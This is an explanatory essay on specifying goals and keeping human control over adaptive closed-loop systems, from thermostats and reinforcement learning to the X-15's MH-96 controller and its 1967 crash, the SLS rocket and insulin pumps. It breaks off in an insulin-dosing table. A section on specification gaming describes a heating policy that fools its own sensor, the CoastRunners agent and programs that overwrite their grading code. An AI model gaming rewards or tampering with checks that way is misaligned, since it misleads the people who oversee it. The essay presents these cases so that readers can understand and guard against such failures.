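# Specifying goals and retaining human control in closed-loop adaptive AI systems

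## How a system that senses and adjusts itself pursues a goal

A closed-loop system measures the results of its own actions and uses the measurement to choose its next action. Household thermostats, autopilots, some insulin pumps and the cooling plants of large data centres all do this. An adaptive closed-loop system also changes its own settings, or its rule for choosing actions, in response to what it measures. People give such a system an objective, the quantity it should raise or lower, and it then acts by itself, often faster than anyone could check.

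Before a system can pursue a goal, someone has to turn the goal into a quantity the system can measure, and the system can do well on that quantity while failing to do what people wanted. A system that keeps revising the rule it follows is also harder to control, because the people responsible for it need to know when a revision has gone wrong and be able to reverse it. A heated room shows how both problems arise.

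### A heater and a thermometer

An open-loop heater runs at a preset power and measures nothing. Suppose the occupants of a room want it at 20°C, and the heater warms it by 15 degrees. The room reaches 20°C when it is 5°C outdoors, but only 10°C on a night at −5°C. The Stanford lecture notes *Feedback control systems* show the same weakness in an electrically heated plate with a target of 150°F. If the heater is 10% weaker than the designer assumed, the plate ends up 8°F short.

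A closed-loop heater has a sensor. The controller subtracts the sensor's reading from the set point, the value it tries to hold, which here is 20°C. It multiplies that error by a number K, and the heater warms the room by the resulting number of degrees above the outdoor temperature. K is the gain, a measure of how strongly the controller responds to a given error. If the sensor is accurate, the room settles at the temperature T where

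T = 5 + K × (20 − T), which gives T = (5 + 20K) / (1 + K).

With K = 4 the room settles at 17°C, where the error is 3 degrees and the heater supplies 4 × 3 = 12 degrees of warming, enough to raise the room from 5°C to 17°C. With K = 14 it settles at 19°C. The room never quite reaches 20°C, because at that temperature the error would be zero and the heater would be off. Many real controllers close this gap by adding a term that accumulates the error over time. But even without that term, the loop reduces the effect of weather that nobody planned for. If the temperature outdoors drops by 10 degrees, the room cools by only 2 degrees with K = 4 and two-thirds of a degree with K = 14.

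Now someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, so that it reads 3°C too high. With K = 14, the reading settles at 19.2°C and the room at 16.2°C. Raising the gain further only brings the room closer to 17°C, the temperature at which the faulty reading equals the set point. The lamp lowers the room temperature by 2.4 degrees with K = 4 and by 2.8 degrees with K = 14, so the stronger controller, which compensates better for the weather, also passes on more of the sensor's error. The course notes *Feedback systems and their effects* describe this as a general property of high gain and advise designers to pick robust, stable sensors. Anyone looking only at the display will think the heating has improved slightly, from 19.0°C to 19.2°C.

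High gain has another drawback. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists two bad properties of feedback: it feeds measurement noise into the system, and it may cause instability. Suppose the heater responds to a reading that is an hour old, and the room reaches its new temperature within the hour. With K = 4 and the room at 18°C, the heater supplies 8 degrees and the room falls to 13°C. An hour later it supplies 28 degrees and the room climbs to 33°C, after which the heater shuts off and the room drops to 5°C. These swings continue indefinitely, although the same gain works well when the reading is current.

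### Changing the rule as well as the action

So far K has stayed where the installer set it. The loop that reads the thermometer and sets the heat is the inner loop. An adaptation loop changes the rule the inner loop uses to set the heat, which in this room means changing K. Suppose half of the heating elements burn out. A gain of 14 now has the effect of a gain of 7, and the room cools from 19°C to about 18.1°C. An adaptation loop could compare each night's error with a permitted error of one degree and raise K until the room is back at 19°C, which happens at K = 28.

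The textbook *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) defines an adaptive control system as one that measures an index of its own performance, compares it with the desired index and modifies the controller to close the gap. It calls ordinary feedback level 1 and the adaptation loop level 2, and adds that in practice there is often a level 3, which monitors whether the conditions for sound adaptation hold. The definition excludes some devices that look adaptive. For example, a jet's autopilot may take its gains from a table of speeds and altitudes, but its adaptation is open-loop if nothing checks whether the new gains worked.

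Adaptation has drawbacks, as a simulation by Landau and colleagues shows. The natural frequency of their simulated plant (the system a controller acts on) fell from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through. An ordinary fixed controller then performed badly. A robust fixed controller, designed with a wider margin for error, responded a little more slowly from the start but stayed acceptable throughout. An adaptive controller recovered its original performance after a transition period, but an oscillation remained because its internal model was simpler than the plant. Filtering removed the oscillation but slowed the adaptation. Landau and colleagues recommend designing a robust fixed controller first and then adding adaptation to it.

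An adaptation loop also needs some way to tell in which direction to move. One method, model-reference adaptive control, has the engineer write the goal as a reference model, a simulated system that responds exactly as the real one should. The difference between the real and the simulated response then drives the adjustment. In simplified form:

new setting = old setting − step size × current signal × tracking error.

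*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates adaptive control on a simulated joint whose damping coefficient drops suddenly from 10 to 0.1, as if thick grease had turned to thin oil. The controller soon retunes itself and keeps following the commanded angle. Its settings need not converge on the joint's true values, because the method is designed only to keep tracking errors small. Other designs first estimate a model of the system being controlled, then compute the controller as though the estimate were correct. They need informative data, and collecting it can mean disturbing the quantity that the controller should hold steady.

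None of these mechanisms corrects for the lamp. If the adaptation loop is set to bring the reading within half a degree of the set point, it raises K from 14 to 23. The reading climbs to 19.5°C, but the room only to 16.5°C. The reading now meets the target, and the system runs at a higher gain, closer to the point at which a delay would make it oscillate.

### A policy trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high score, the reward. It acts on its surroundings, observes the response and forms better actions; *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) remarks that the same words would define adaptive control. Vernade and colleagues give the translation. What one field calls a policy the other calls a controller, and a reward is a cost with its sign reversed. The learner looks for the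 policy that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For the heated room, a designer might choose this reward:

reward = −(20 − reading)² − w × (heat)²

The weight w sets how heavily the reward penalizes energy use relative to a cold room. If the policy earns this reward for the state in which the room settles, the best choice is 15 / (1 + w) degrees of heat. With w = 1/4 that is 12 degrees and the room settles at 17°C; with w = 1/14 it is 14 degrees and the room settles at 19°C. The plain thermostat reached the same temperatures with K = 4 and K = 14. Whoever picks w therefore also picks the room's temperature, perhaps without noticing. The lamp makes the room colder here too. With w = 1/14, the best policy leaves the room at 16.2°C instead of 19°C.

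The fields differ more in how they decide whether to trust a rule. Vernade and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as having developed in simulators, where a learner can fail many times without doing damage and progress is measured by benchmark scores. Control engineers work on physical plants and require a proof of stability before they try to optimize performance. A common proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that never increases while the system runs. A policy's reward in a simulator does not prove that the policy will keep the building stable.

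A closed-loop device may or may not learn, though people often call such devices artificial intelligence. Five heaters with the same wall dial could differ as follows.

| Heater | What changes while it runs | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with fixed K | the heat | no |
| Thermostat with a table of gains for different weather | the heat, and K by look-up | no |
| Thermostat with an adaptation loop | the heat, and K according to measured performance | it tunes one number in a fixed formula |
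| Trained policy, frozen before installation | the heat | only before installation |
| Trained policy that continues training | the heat, and potentially the whole rule | yes, in use |

An inspector can test a fixed rule once and expect it to behave the same way next year under the same conditions. If the system is still changing the rule, the version in use next year may differ from the one that passed the test.

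### Where the goal gets written down

In all these designs, people specify the goal through several choices. They choose the signal, and a thermometer by the window defines a different goal from one by the radiator, even with the dial at the same number. They choose the target or reward, including weights such as w. They also set constraints, which are limits the system may not cross no matter how much doing so would improve the objective. For example, the heater's surface must stay below 60°C. A constraint differs from a penalty in the reward because a policy will incur a penalty whenever the gain elsewhere is large enough.

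In an adaptive system, people also write the rule for adaptation, which specifies how performance is measured, how large each adjustment may be, and what range the settings must stay within. An installer might limit the gain K to values between 1 and 20. The upper limit prevents runaway gain, but it also prevents the system from compensating for the half-broken heater, which needed K = 28.

### Proxies and specification gaming

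The sensor reading is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, here to be warm. Most written goals rest on proxies, and some mislead badly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a healthcare screening system that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, who had unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illness.

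Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose the learned heating policy can also switch the lamp on and off. With w = 1/14, the best reward it can get with the lamp off is −15. With the lamp on, it can get −9.6, because the reading is closer to 20°C and the heater uses less energy. Training therefore favours turning the lamp on, and the room drops from 19°C to 16.2°C. The policy can learn to do this without any notion of deceit, because all it needs is an available action that raises its reward.

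Hadshar describes a similar, well-known case in which OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent found that it could collect more points by circling in one spot, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, than by finishing. Designers can add bonuses for progress without creating this particular loophole. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues about bonuses of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ rates how promising a situation is, s is the situation before a move and s′ is the one after it. The agent earns the bonus by moving to a better position and loses it by moving back, so it gains nothing by going in circles. The policy that was best for the original objective remains the best, so these bonuses cannot correct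 an objective that was wrong to start with.

Sometimes the problem is less the reward than what the environment allows the system to do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning and distinguishes systems that exploit a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment. In the heated room, a designer could rewrite the reward or take away the lamp switch. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such behaviour, also distinguishes gaming an evaluation from tampering with the code that computes the score. A program that stores the expected answers instead of solving the problem is gaming the evaluation, while one that overwrites its grading function with one that always returns a pass is tampering with the code.

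Gaming is easy to confuse with other failures that need different remedies. When someone leaves a lamp by an ordinary thermostat, the sensor reads wrongly, but the system did not seek out the error, and moving the lamp fixes the problem. A gaming policy will look for another route to the same score. Instability usually lowers the score, since a room that swings between 5°C and 33°C does badly on any sensible measure, whereas gaming leaves the score looking excellent. Hadshar also distinguishes gaming from lack of ability and from goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. She concedes that the border can be a matter of judgment. For example, a language model that states falsehoods may be exploiting its objective or may lack the ability to do better.

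*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. It adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree, and recommends logging real measures of the task separately from the reward. For example, a drone rewarded for covering users with a signal may hover near them while its battery drains dangerously, and the reward alone will not reveal this. The problem also arises after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests models in eight settings for gaming in deployment, where a trained model exploits flaws in the task it is given.

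### Staying in control

It is tempting to say that the occupants control the heater as long as it obeys the dial. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, propose a more demanding standard. For them control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway (nobody controls the sunrise). Whoever sets the goal needs four things:

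- the ability to set goals and to reset them when circumstances change;
- a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention;
- requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter whatever the environment does;
- subsystems whose own goals are sufficiently aligned with the larger one.

Chin and colleagues' running example, a thermostat, illustrates the requirements. A heating system lacks variety if its heater is too weak for a blizzard or if it measures the temperature only once a year. A powerful heater whose settings never allow full power has the capacity but cannot use it. Alignment fails if a separate energy manager, meant to lower bills, cuts the heat every time the thermostat raises it. Tighter rules for keeping subsystems aligned tend to leave them less room to respond, as the cap on K did.

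On this account, the occupants of the lamp-lit room have lost some control even though the dial works perfectly, because they can no longer get the warmth they wanted. They can make up for the broken sensing by resetting the goal, since turning the dial to 23°C returns the room to 19°C. Control also depends on whose goal is at issue, and a landlord who cares only about keeping the bill low may be achieving that goal.

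The definition's breadth has drawbacks. Chin and colleagues leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so two people can disagree about whether a room at 19°C counts as success. They also discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can perturb a social system but never control it. Chin and colleagues answer that by control they mean shaping conditions so that the desired outcome reliably follows, which makes the dispute partly about the meaning of "control". The vagueness does less harm for an engineered device, because somebody can specify the tolerance as a number.

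In practice people exercise control over an adaptive system in several ways:

- They set or reset the goal, by turning the dial or changing the weight on energy.
- They bound the system, with a limit on the heater's surface temperature or on the range of K.
- They approve changes, so that a new K takes effect only after a person accepts it.
- They override it, for example by running the heater at full power for an evening. An override replaces the system's choice for the moment and leaves the objective alone.
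- They stop it, either by cutting the power or by freezing the adaptation while the heating stays on.
- They roll it back to an earlier version or setting, such as last month's K.

These interventions can interfere with one another. If someone overrides the heater by switching it off overnight, an adaptation loop that keeps running will measure a large error and raise K, so the override unintentionally changes the rule. Freezing the adaptation during the override avoids this. Rolling back restores the old K but does not repair heating elements that have since failed, so the old K no longer suits the heater. Stopping the heater lets the room cool to 5°C, which may be worse than the fault.

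*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control takes place before or during operation, at the level of the machine or its operators, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place at the level of policy and governance, or after the event, and often works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid the next one. Capping K is control. Reading through a month of logs is oversight, and a rollback prompted by those logs is a repair. Oversight meant to prevent harm still needs some form of control, since an alarm is useless if nobody can act on it. The distinction depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, an inspector at the end of a production line can count as part of the line or as oversight of it.

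Both can be formally in place without working. Manheim and Homewood note that a person whose job is to approve a computed decision may do so only as a formality, and that a fuel injector works too fast for anyone to intervene. Repair afterward works only if the harm is reversible, as a fraudulent bank transfer sometimes is. A change in use can also remove a safeguard, as when a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain carries only children. As a rough measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the share of cases supervised by the share of failures detected and the share of detected failures remedied. If each share is 80%, about half of the failures are remedied.

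They treat detection as essential, but the heated room shows that it can fail even when the records are complete. The thermostat's log shows 19.2°C on every line, so an auditor would need a second thermometer to discover the lamp.

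## The self-adjusting flight controls of the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it flew at up to six times the speed of sound or climbed above 350,000 feet before gliding to a landing. The third of the programme's three aircraft, X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96, built by Honeywell, which changed its own gain in flight. X-15-3 flew with this controller 65 times, starting on 20 December 1961. On the last flight, on 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

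The engineers wanted an adaptive controller because the density of the air around the X-15 changed greatly during a flight. In dense air a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply, while in very thin air the same movement does almost nothing. A gain that suits high altitude can therefore be dangerously high at lower altitude. Unlike a stored table of gains for different speeds and altitudes, the MH-96 did not require reliable air measurements throughout the flight or a good knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

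### Raising the gain until the controls oscillate

The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. The controller passed this command through a simple reference model of the ideal response:

model rate = commanded rate × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time since the command, and τ is a third of a second in roll and half a second in pitch. If the pilot asked for a roll of 10 degrees per second, the model reached 6.3 degrees per second after a third of a second and 9.5 after one second. Gyroscopes measured the aircraft's actual rate. The controller multiplied the difference between the model's rate and the actual rate by the gain and moved the tail to reduce that difference.

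A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, but above a critical gain the controls began to oscillate, as the heater in the previous section did when it responded to an old reading. The critical gain changed during the flight. If the tail became half as effective, the critical gain roughly doubled.

Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how the MH-96 looked for this point. A filter passed only the part of the control signal near the frequency at which the mechanism that moved the tail would naturally oscillate. The gain computer measured the size of that part and compared it with a fixed threshold. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 paper that reconstructs the controller, write the rule as

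y = |filtered control output| − threshold.

The system raised the gain when y was negative and lowered it when y was positive. With a threshold of 1 unit, for example, an oscillation of 0.4 gives y = −0.6, so the gain rises, and an oscillation of 1.5 gives y = 0.5, so the gain falls. The gain should therefore settle at a level that keeps the controls oscillating slightly all the time.

The tremble was a proxy for the highest safe gain. No instrument could directly measure how close the loop was to instability, but a small oscillation at the right frequency appears at about the gain where instability begins, whatever the speed and altitude. This works only if nothing else produces a signal at that frequency and the oscillation always reaches the gain computer. The method also left little room for error. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo,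 Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) notes that the MH-96 ran with essentially no gain margin, which is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. Its designers also did not explicitly consider phase margin, the amount of extra delay the loop can tolerate.

### When the oscillation gave the wrong answer

*Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), NASA's review of the whole programme, reports that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time. Turbulence, airframe vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contained some of the frequencies the filter let through. The gain computer could not distinguish these from the start of an instability, so it lowered the gain. The pilot usually did not notice, but on one flight electrical noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small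 rockets that turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail to work.

Low gain was more serious at high altitude because it could turn off those rockets, called reaction controls. The MH-96 switched them on when its gain was high, treating high gain as a sign of thin air. A sharp movement of the stick could therefore lower the gain and switch the rockets off where the pilot needed them most. Engineers added a filter and a limiter to reduce the effect of large, slow stick movements on the gain computer. They also changed the switching logic so that a brief dip in gain would not turn the rockets off.

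One cause of the opposite error, too much gain, was slack in the mechanical linkages to the tail. The slack absorbed small oscillations, so the gain computer didn't detect them and kept raising the gain. When a larger disturbance took up the slack, the loop closed at a gain well above the critical value and the pilot's stick shook. The problem was worst during descent from high altitude, because the gain was already at its maximum and the tail was rapidly becoming effective again. Engineers fitted flow restrictors that slowed the servos to about the speed of the tail actuators, and made the gain computer cut the gain faster. These changes removed most of the shaking.

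The more dangerous cause was saturation. An electronic circuit saturates when its input is so large that its output cannot rise further, so any smaller signal added to that input is lost. If a large, slow command saturated the MH-96's electronics, it hid the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The filtered output fell, y became negative, and the gain rose past the critical value while the aircraft was making its most violent movements.

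Actuators can also saturate, in speed as well as position. The X-15's tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. If the controller commanded 52 degrees per second for half a second, the tail would move only 13 of the 26 degrees commanded. When the controller then reversed its command, the tail would lag behind, and its late correction could increase the motion it was supposed to stop. The same two surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, moving together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. A large pitch command could use up all their available speed and leave none for roll. NASA recorded two flights on which this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, with the pitch gain far above its critical value.

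Before the MH-96 flew, the older and weaker stabilizing system had made the tail structure resonate in flight. The MH-96 had much larger gains, so its engineers added a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies, to keep the controller from exciting the structure. But the filter delayed the signal, and the delay caused new oscillations. The engineers found an acceptable compromise only after lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain.

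### What pilots gained and what they could no longer feel

Pilots rated the adaptive aircraft about the same as the two fixed-gain X-15s in most phases of flight. The adaptive system, the MH-96, kept the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly an oscillation dies away, at about 0.5. In the fixed-gain aircraft the ratio varied but stayed above 0.3 in reasonably dense air, and pilots could not feel the difference. The MH-96 was clearly better during re-entry into the atmosphere. Its higher gain damped the oscillations before the deceleration forces built up, while in the fixed-gain aircraft they often continued into the phase where a badly timed correction could make them worse.

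In the NASA report, an X-15 pilot calls the adaptive aircraft vastly superior outside the atmosphere and during entry, mainly because it left him time to check other instruments. It is less clear how much the adaptive controls improved the flying itself, because Holleman found in *Summary of High-Altitude and Entry Flight Control Experience* that pilots performed similarly with all the reaction-control systems they tried.

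The controller coped well with changes to the aircraft. Engineers added and removed wing-tip pods, fitted a distorted tail panel from another aircraft, and coated one side of the tail with half an inch of heat-resistant material. None of these changes affected the handling. In a simulator, they altered the aerodynamics until the aircraft was impossible to fly unaided, and it still handled acceptably with the MH-96 working near its critical gain.

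This compensation also hid information from the pilot. Pilots can normally feel the landing gear extend because it shifts the aircraft's balance, but the MH-96 cancelled that shift. An aircraft losing speed normally drops its nose and the force on the stick changes, but the X-15-3 held its attitude and the stick felt the same. When landing, pilots had to push the stick forward just as they levelled off to keep the aircraft from climbing. Some set a nose-down trim beforehand to make the stick feel more natural. Thompson and Welsh attribute these effects to the stick commanding a rate of rotation, which is also possible with a fixed-gain controller. The adaptation did help conceal component failures, because when one of two parallel channels failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate. Technicians found eight electronic failures only when they checked the equipment on the ground.

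Pilots kept several means of control:

- A mechanical linkage still ran from the stick to the tail actuators, as in the other X-15s.
- A separate stick on the left worked the reaction rockets directly through mechanical valves.
- The pilot could switch off the automatic modes that held a chosen attitude or angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.
- He could also reduce the gain by hand or disengage the MH-96 altogether.

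Some of these controls conflicted with the automatic system. On 20 April 1962, on the MH-96's fourth flight, Neil Armstrong pushed the stick forward to lower the nose while a hold mode was working to keep the angle of attack constant. The aircraft skipped back up off the atmosphere and flew far off course. Lorenzo and colleagues reconstructed the flight and concluded that poor damping and heavily loaded roll and yaw controls also contributed.

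The mechanical linkage let the pilot move the tail if the electronics failed, but it also let him make commands larger than the electronics could handle, which saturated them. Thompson and Welsh note that replacing the mechanical backup with an electric stick could have prevented this saturation. The pilot would then have depended completely on the electronics.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

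Barshi, Statler and Orr set out the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Adams separated from the B-52 at 10:30:07 with everything working. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, an experiment in the right wing-tip pod began to arc, and electrical noise spread to the aircraft's other systems for nearly three minutes. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor under flight conditions, because the programme did not require such tests for equipment it considered inessential to flight safety.

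The noise lowered the MH-96's gain and slowed its return to higher values. The reaction rockets switched on at the 90% gain level and off at the 60% level, so they remained off for nearly all the flight above the atmosphere. Adams had no indicator to show that they were off. As Thompson and Welsh point out, the rockets also happened to come back on just before each manoeuvre he had to perform, so the aircraft seemed to respond normally.

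At 10:31:28 warning lights showed faults in the computer that supplied Adams's flight data. He reported them and continued with the planned experiments. He rocked the wings further than the plan specified, and the aircraft began drifting slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had disengaged, and re-engaged them within about five seconds.

Shortly after the peak of the climb, at about 260,000 feet, Adams switched to the left-hand stick to work the rockets himself. His attitude indicator was in a special precision mode, but his movements suggest he was reading it as if it were in normal mode. His corrections turned the nose further from the direction of flight. He also left the MH-96 engaged, although the procedure was to disengage it when using that stick.

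Ground controllers had seen erratic data, a mismatch between radar and onboard measurements, and unusually large tail movements. But the flight controller kept reassuring Adams, and at 10:33:25 told him he was in "real good shape". At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. By then the aircraft was flying sideways at about five times the speed of sound.

During the spin, the large commands and fast rotation masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, so all the gains rose to their maximum. About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope registered the fast yaw as a fault and switched off the yaw damper, again without informing the pilot. After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees.

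At 10:34:37 the tail surfaces began to oscillate. They moved through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, so each full cycle took about a second and a half. Adams now had no effective control of pitch or roll. As the aircraft fell into denser air, the swings produced larger and larger forces, which broke it apart 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight was very likely recoverable if the ground controllers had aborted it when the first faults appeared. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended displaying the aircraft's heading in the control room and screening pilots for vertigo. The display made sense because the controllers could not see that the aircraft was turning sideways. The case for vertigo is weaker, since Barshi and colleagues found no evidence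 that disorientation affected Adams during the powered climb or the experiments.

### Did adaptation cause the accident?

Control engineers have often treated the accident as a failure of adaptive control. Hovakimyan, for instance, attributes the crash to a "non-robust adaptive controller" in a lecture. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight controls.

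Dydek and colleagues gave the most explicit explanation of this kind in a 2008 paper. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, modeling the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spin, while the adaptive gains oscillated. They concluded that the failure had changed the aircraft too much for the adaptation to compensate.

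The 80% loss is an assumption, however, and it produces the drift by making the aircraft asymmetrical. The flight history published by Thompson and Welsh shows instead that electrical noise lowered the gain and switched off the reaction rockets. Dydek and colleagues believed that no recorded flight data were available and took the order of events from the radio transcript. Their simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It shows that a large enough loss of control on one side could have led to a similar crash, but gives little reason to think that such a loss occurred. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) makes only the more cautious claim that the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

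Orr, Statler and Barshi, three members of the 2014 review, attribute the accident to a wider set of failures in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014). Failures in the electrical power, the flight controls and the instruments affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. In their slides, Barshi and colleagues say that the arcing experiment triggered the accident and that the MH-96 contributed to it. The controller had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and its design allowed an internal failure to interfere with the pilot's control. They also hold that the oscillation the controller induced produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft.

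This account has the better evidence about the flight itself, because Orr, Statler and Barshi used reconstructed flight data as well as simulations of the controller. In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, a paper on rocket control, Orr and VanZwieten are more specific about the MH-96's part. They write that large pilot commands saturated its electronics and disabled the gain adjustment, and that this contributed to the loss.

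The adaptation contributed to the break-up if a lower gain would have prevented the tail from oscillating. The gains were at their maximum when the oscillation began because the spin had hidden the signals that should have lowered them. Thompson and Welsh took roughly this position in 1970. They did not blame the accident on the adaptive concept alone, but they refused to absolve it, because the gain was supposed to adjust itself correctly under such practical conditions. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation, but this does not show that a lower gain would have done so, because disengaging it would also have removed the rest of the controller.

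The adaptation also contributed to the reaction rockets being off earlier in the flight. The designers had used the gain to determine when the rockets should work, and the noise lowered the gain. A fixed-gain controller would have needed some other way to switch the rockets on and off.

### Limits on later adaptive controllers

After the 1960s, control theorists concentrated on adaptive methods whose stability they could prove. Dydek and colleagues designed one for the X-15, with a conventional controller as its base and an adaptive correction on top. It deals with saturation by splitting the tracking error:

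error used for adaptation = total error − error due to saturation

When an actuator has reached its limit, part of the error remains whatever the controller's settings are. A controller that keeps adapting to that part can drive its settings further and further in a useless direction. Since the designers know the limit, the controller can calculate that part of the error and ignore it. The adaptation rule also bounds how far the settings can go.

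In simulation, this controller completed the flight despite the assumed 80% loss. Dydek and colleagues infer that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation can't support nearly so broad a claim, because they tested the controller along one planned trajectory. Their stability analysis applies near that trajectory, but a spinning aircraft is far from it. Their saturation rule also covers how far a control surface can move, whereas the X-15's tail had reached a limit on how fast it could move.

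NASA took a more conservative approach for the Space Launch System, the large rocket of its Artemis Moon programme. A conventional controller does the ordinary work, and an adaptive part multiplies its output by a total gain k_T = k₀ + k_a. In an example by Orr and VanZwieten, k₀ is 0.5 and k_a can rise to 1.5, so the adaptation can at most halve or double the conventional response. In simplified notation, k_a changes at the rate

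a × (1 − k_a/k_max) × e² − α × k_a × s − β × (k_T − 1)

where k_max is the upper limit on k_a, and a, α and β are constants that set the strength of each term. The tracking error e raises the gain. The signal s measures unwanted high-frequency oscillation in the control command and lowers it. The last term pulls the total gain back towards 1, the value for the conventional controller alone. At k_a = 1.5 the first term is zero, so even a very large tracking error cannot push the gain any higher.

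The oscillation signal in the rocket's controller comes from the same idea as the MH-96's gain rule but has a different role. The MH-96 raised its gain whenever it detected too little oscillation, so an oscillation it failed to detect led directly to more gain. The rocket's controller raises its gain only when the vehicle is off course, and it doesn't need to oscillate near instability to find its setting. Its digital filters avoid the electrical saturation that affected the MH-96, but the actuators that swivel the engines still have physical limits.

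The cap on the gain limits what the adaptation can repair. If a fault left the controls with 40% of their normal effect, doubling the gain would bring that up to only 80%. The cap also doesn't guarantee stability, because Orr and VanZwieten allow designers to set it slightly above the critical gain for a normal vehicle, in case a fault requires a higher gain. The oscillation signal then has to lower the gain again.

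The rocket first flew with this controller on Artemis I, on 16 November 2022 (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023, *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*). The ascent went as planned, and the first reviews of the data found no hardware or software faults (Sloss, 2023, *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch*). A normal ascent is a weak test of the adaptive part, which should do very little unless something goes wrong. NASA had already tested it under harsher conditions on a modified F/A-18 jet. Engineers deliberately amplified a vibration of the airframe until the control loop became unstable, and the adaptive controller suppressed the vibration in flight.

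## Automated insulin delivery for diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump that delivers insulin, and a control program that runs on the pump or a phone. About every five minutes, the program reads the sensor, predicts glucose levels and sets the next dose. Most commercial systems are called hybrid because the user still has to enter meals.

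The controller needs the prediction because insulin acts slowly. The X-15's controller could move the tail back a moment after moving it, but insulin under the skin keeps lowering glucose for hours, and the pump cannot remove it. Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), and the sensor reads 210 against a target of 110, so two units are enough. If the reading barely changes over half an hour and the controller doesn't account for earlier doses, it will deliver two units at each of six readings, 12 units in all. Controllers therefore track the insulin on board, meaning the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act, and subtract it from each new dose.

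When glucose falls too far, the pump can only stop delivering insulin. The user has to eat sugar, unless the system also delivers glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Low glucose can quickly cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness, whereas high glucose does most of its damage over years. However, a prolonged lack of insulin is also an emergency.

### Choosing doses by predicted cost

The review *Closed-loop therapy* groups the controllers in approved systems into three families. PID controllers respond to the difference between measured and target glucose, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Fuzzy-logic controllers follow graded if-then rules. Model predictive control uses a model of how the person's glucose responds to insulin and food. The controller simulates many sequences of future doses, scores the glucose curve predicted for each, and picks the sequence with the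 best score. It delivers only the first dose, then repeats the process five minutes later with a new reading, so a poor prediction affects one small dose before the controller can revise its plan.

People specify the goal in the cost function. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and the model predicts glucose at three future times for each of two possible doses. The simplest cost function adds up the squared errors, where each error is the difference between predicted glucose and the target. An alternative multiplies the squared error by ten whenever predicted glucose is below the target.

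| Dose | Predicted glucose | Summed squared error | Errors below target weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smaller) | 170, 150, 130 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
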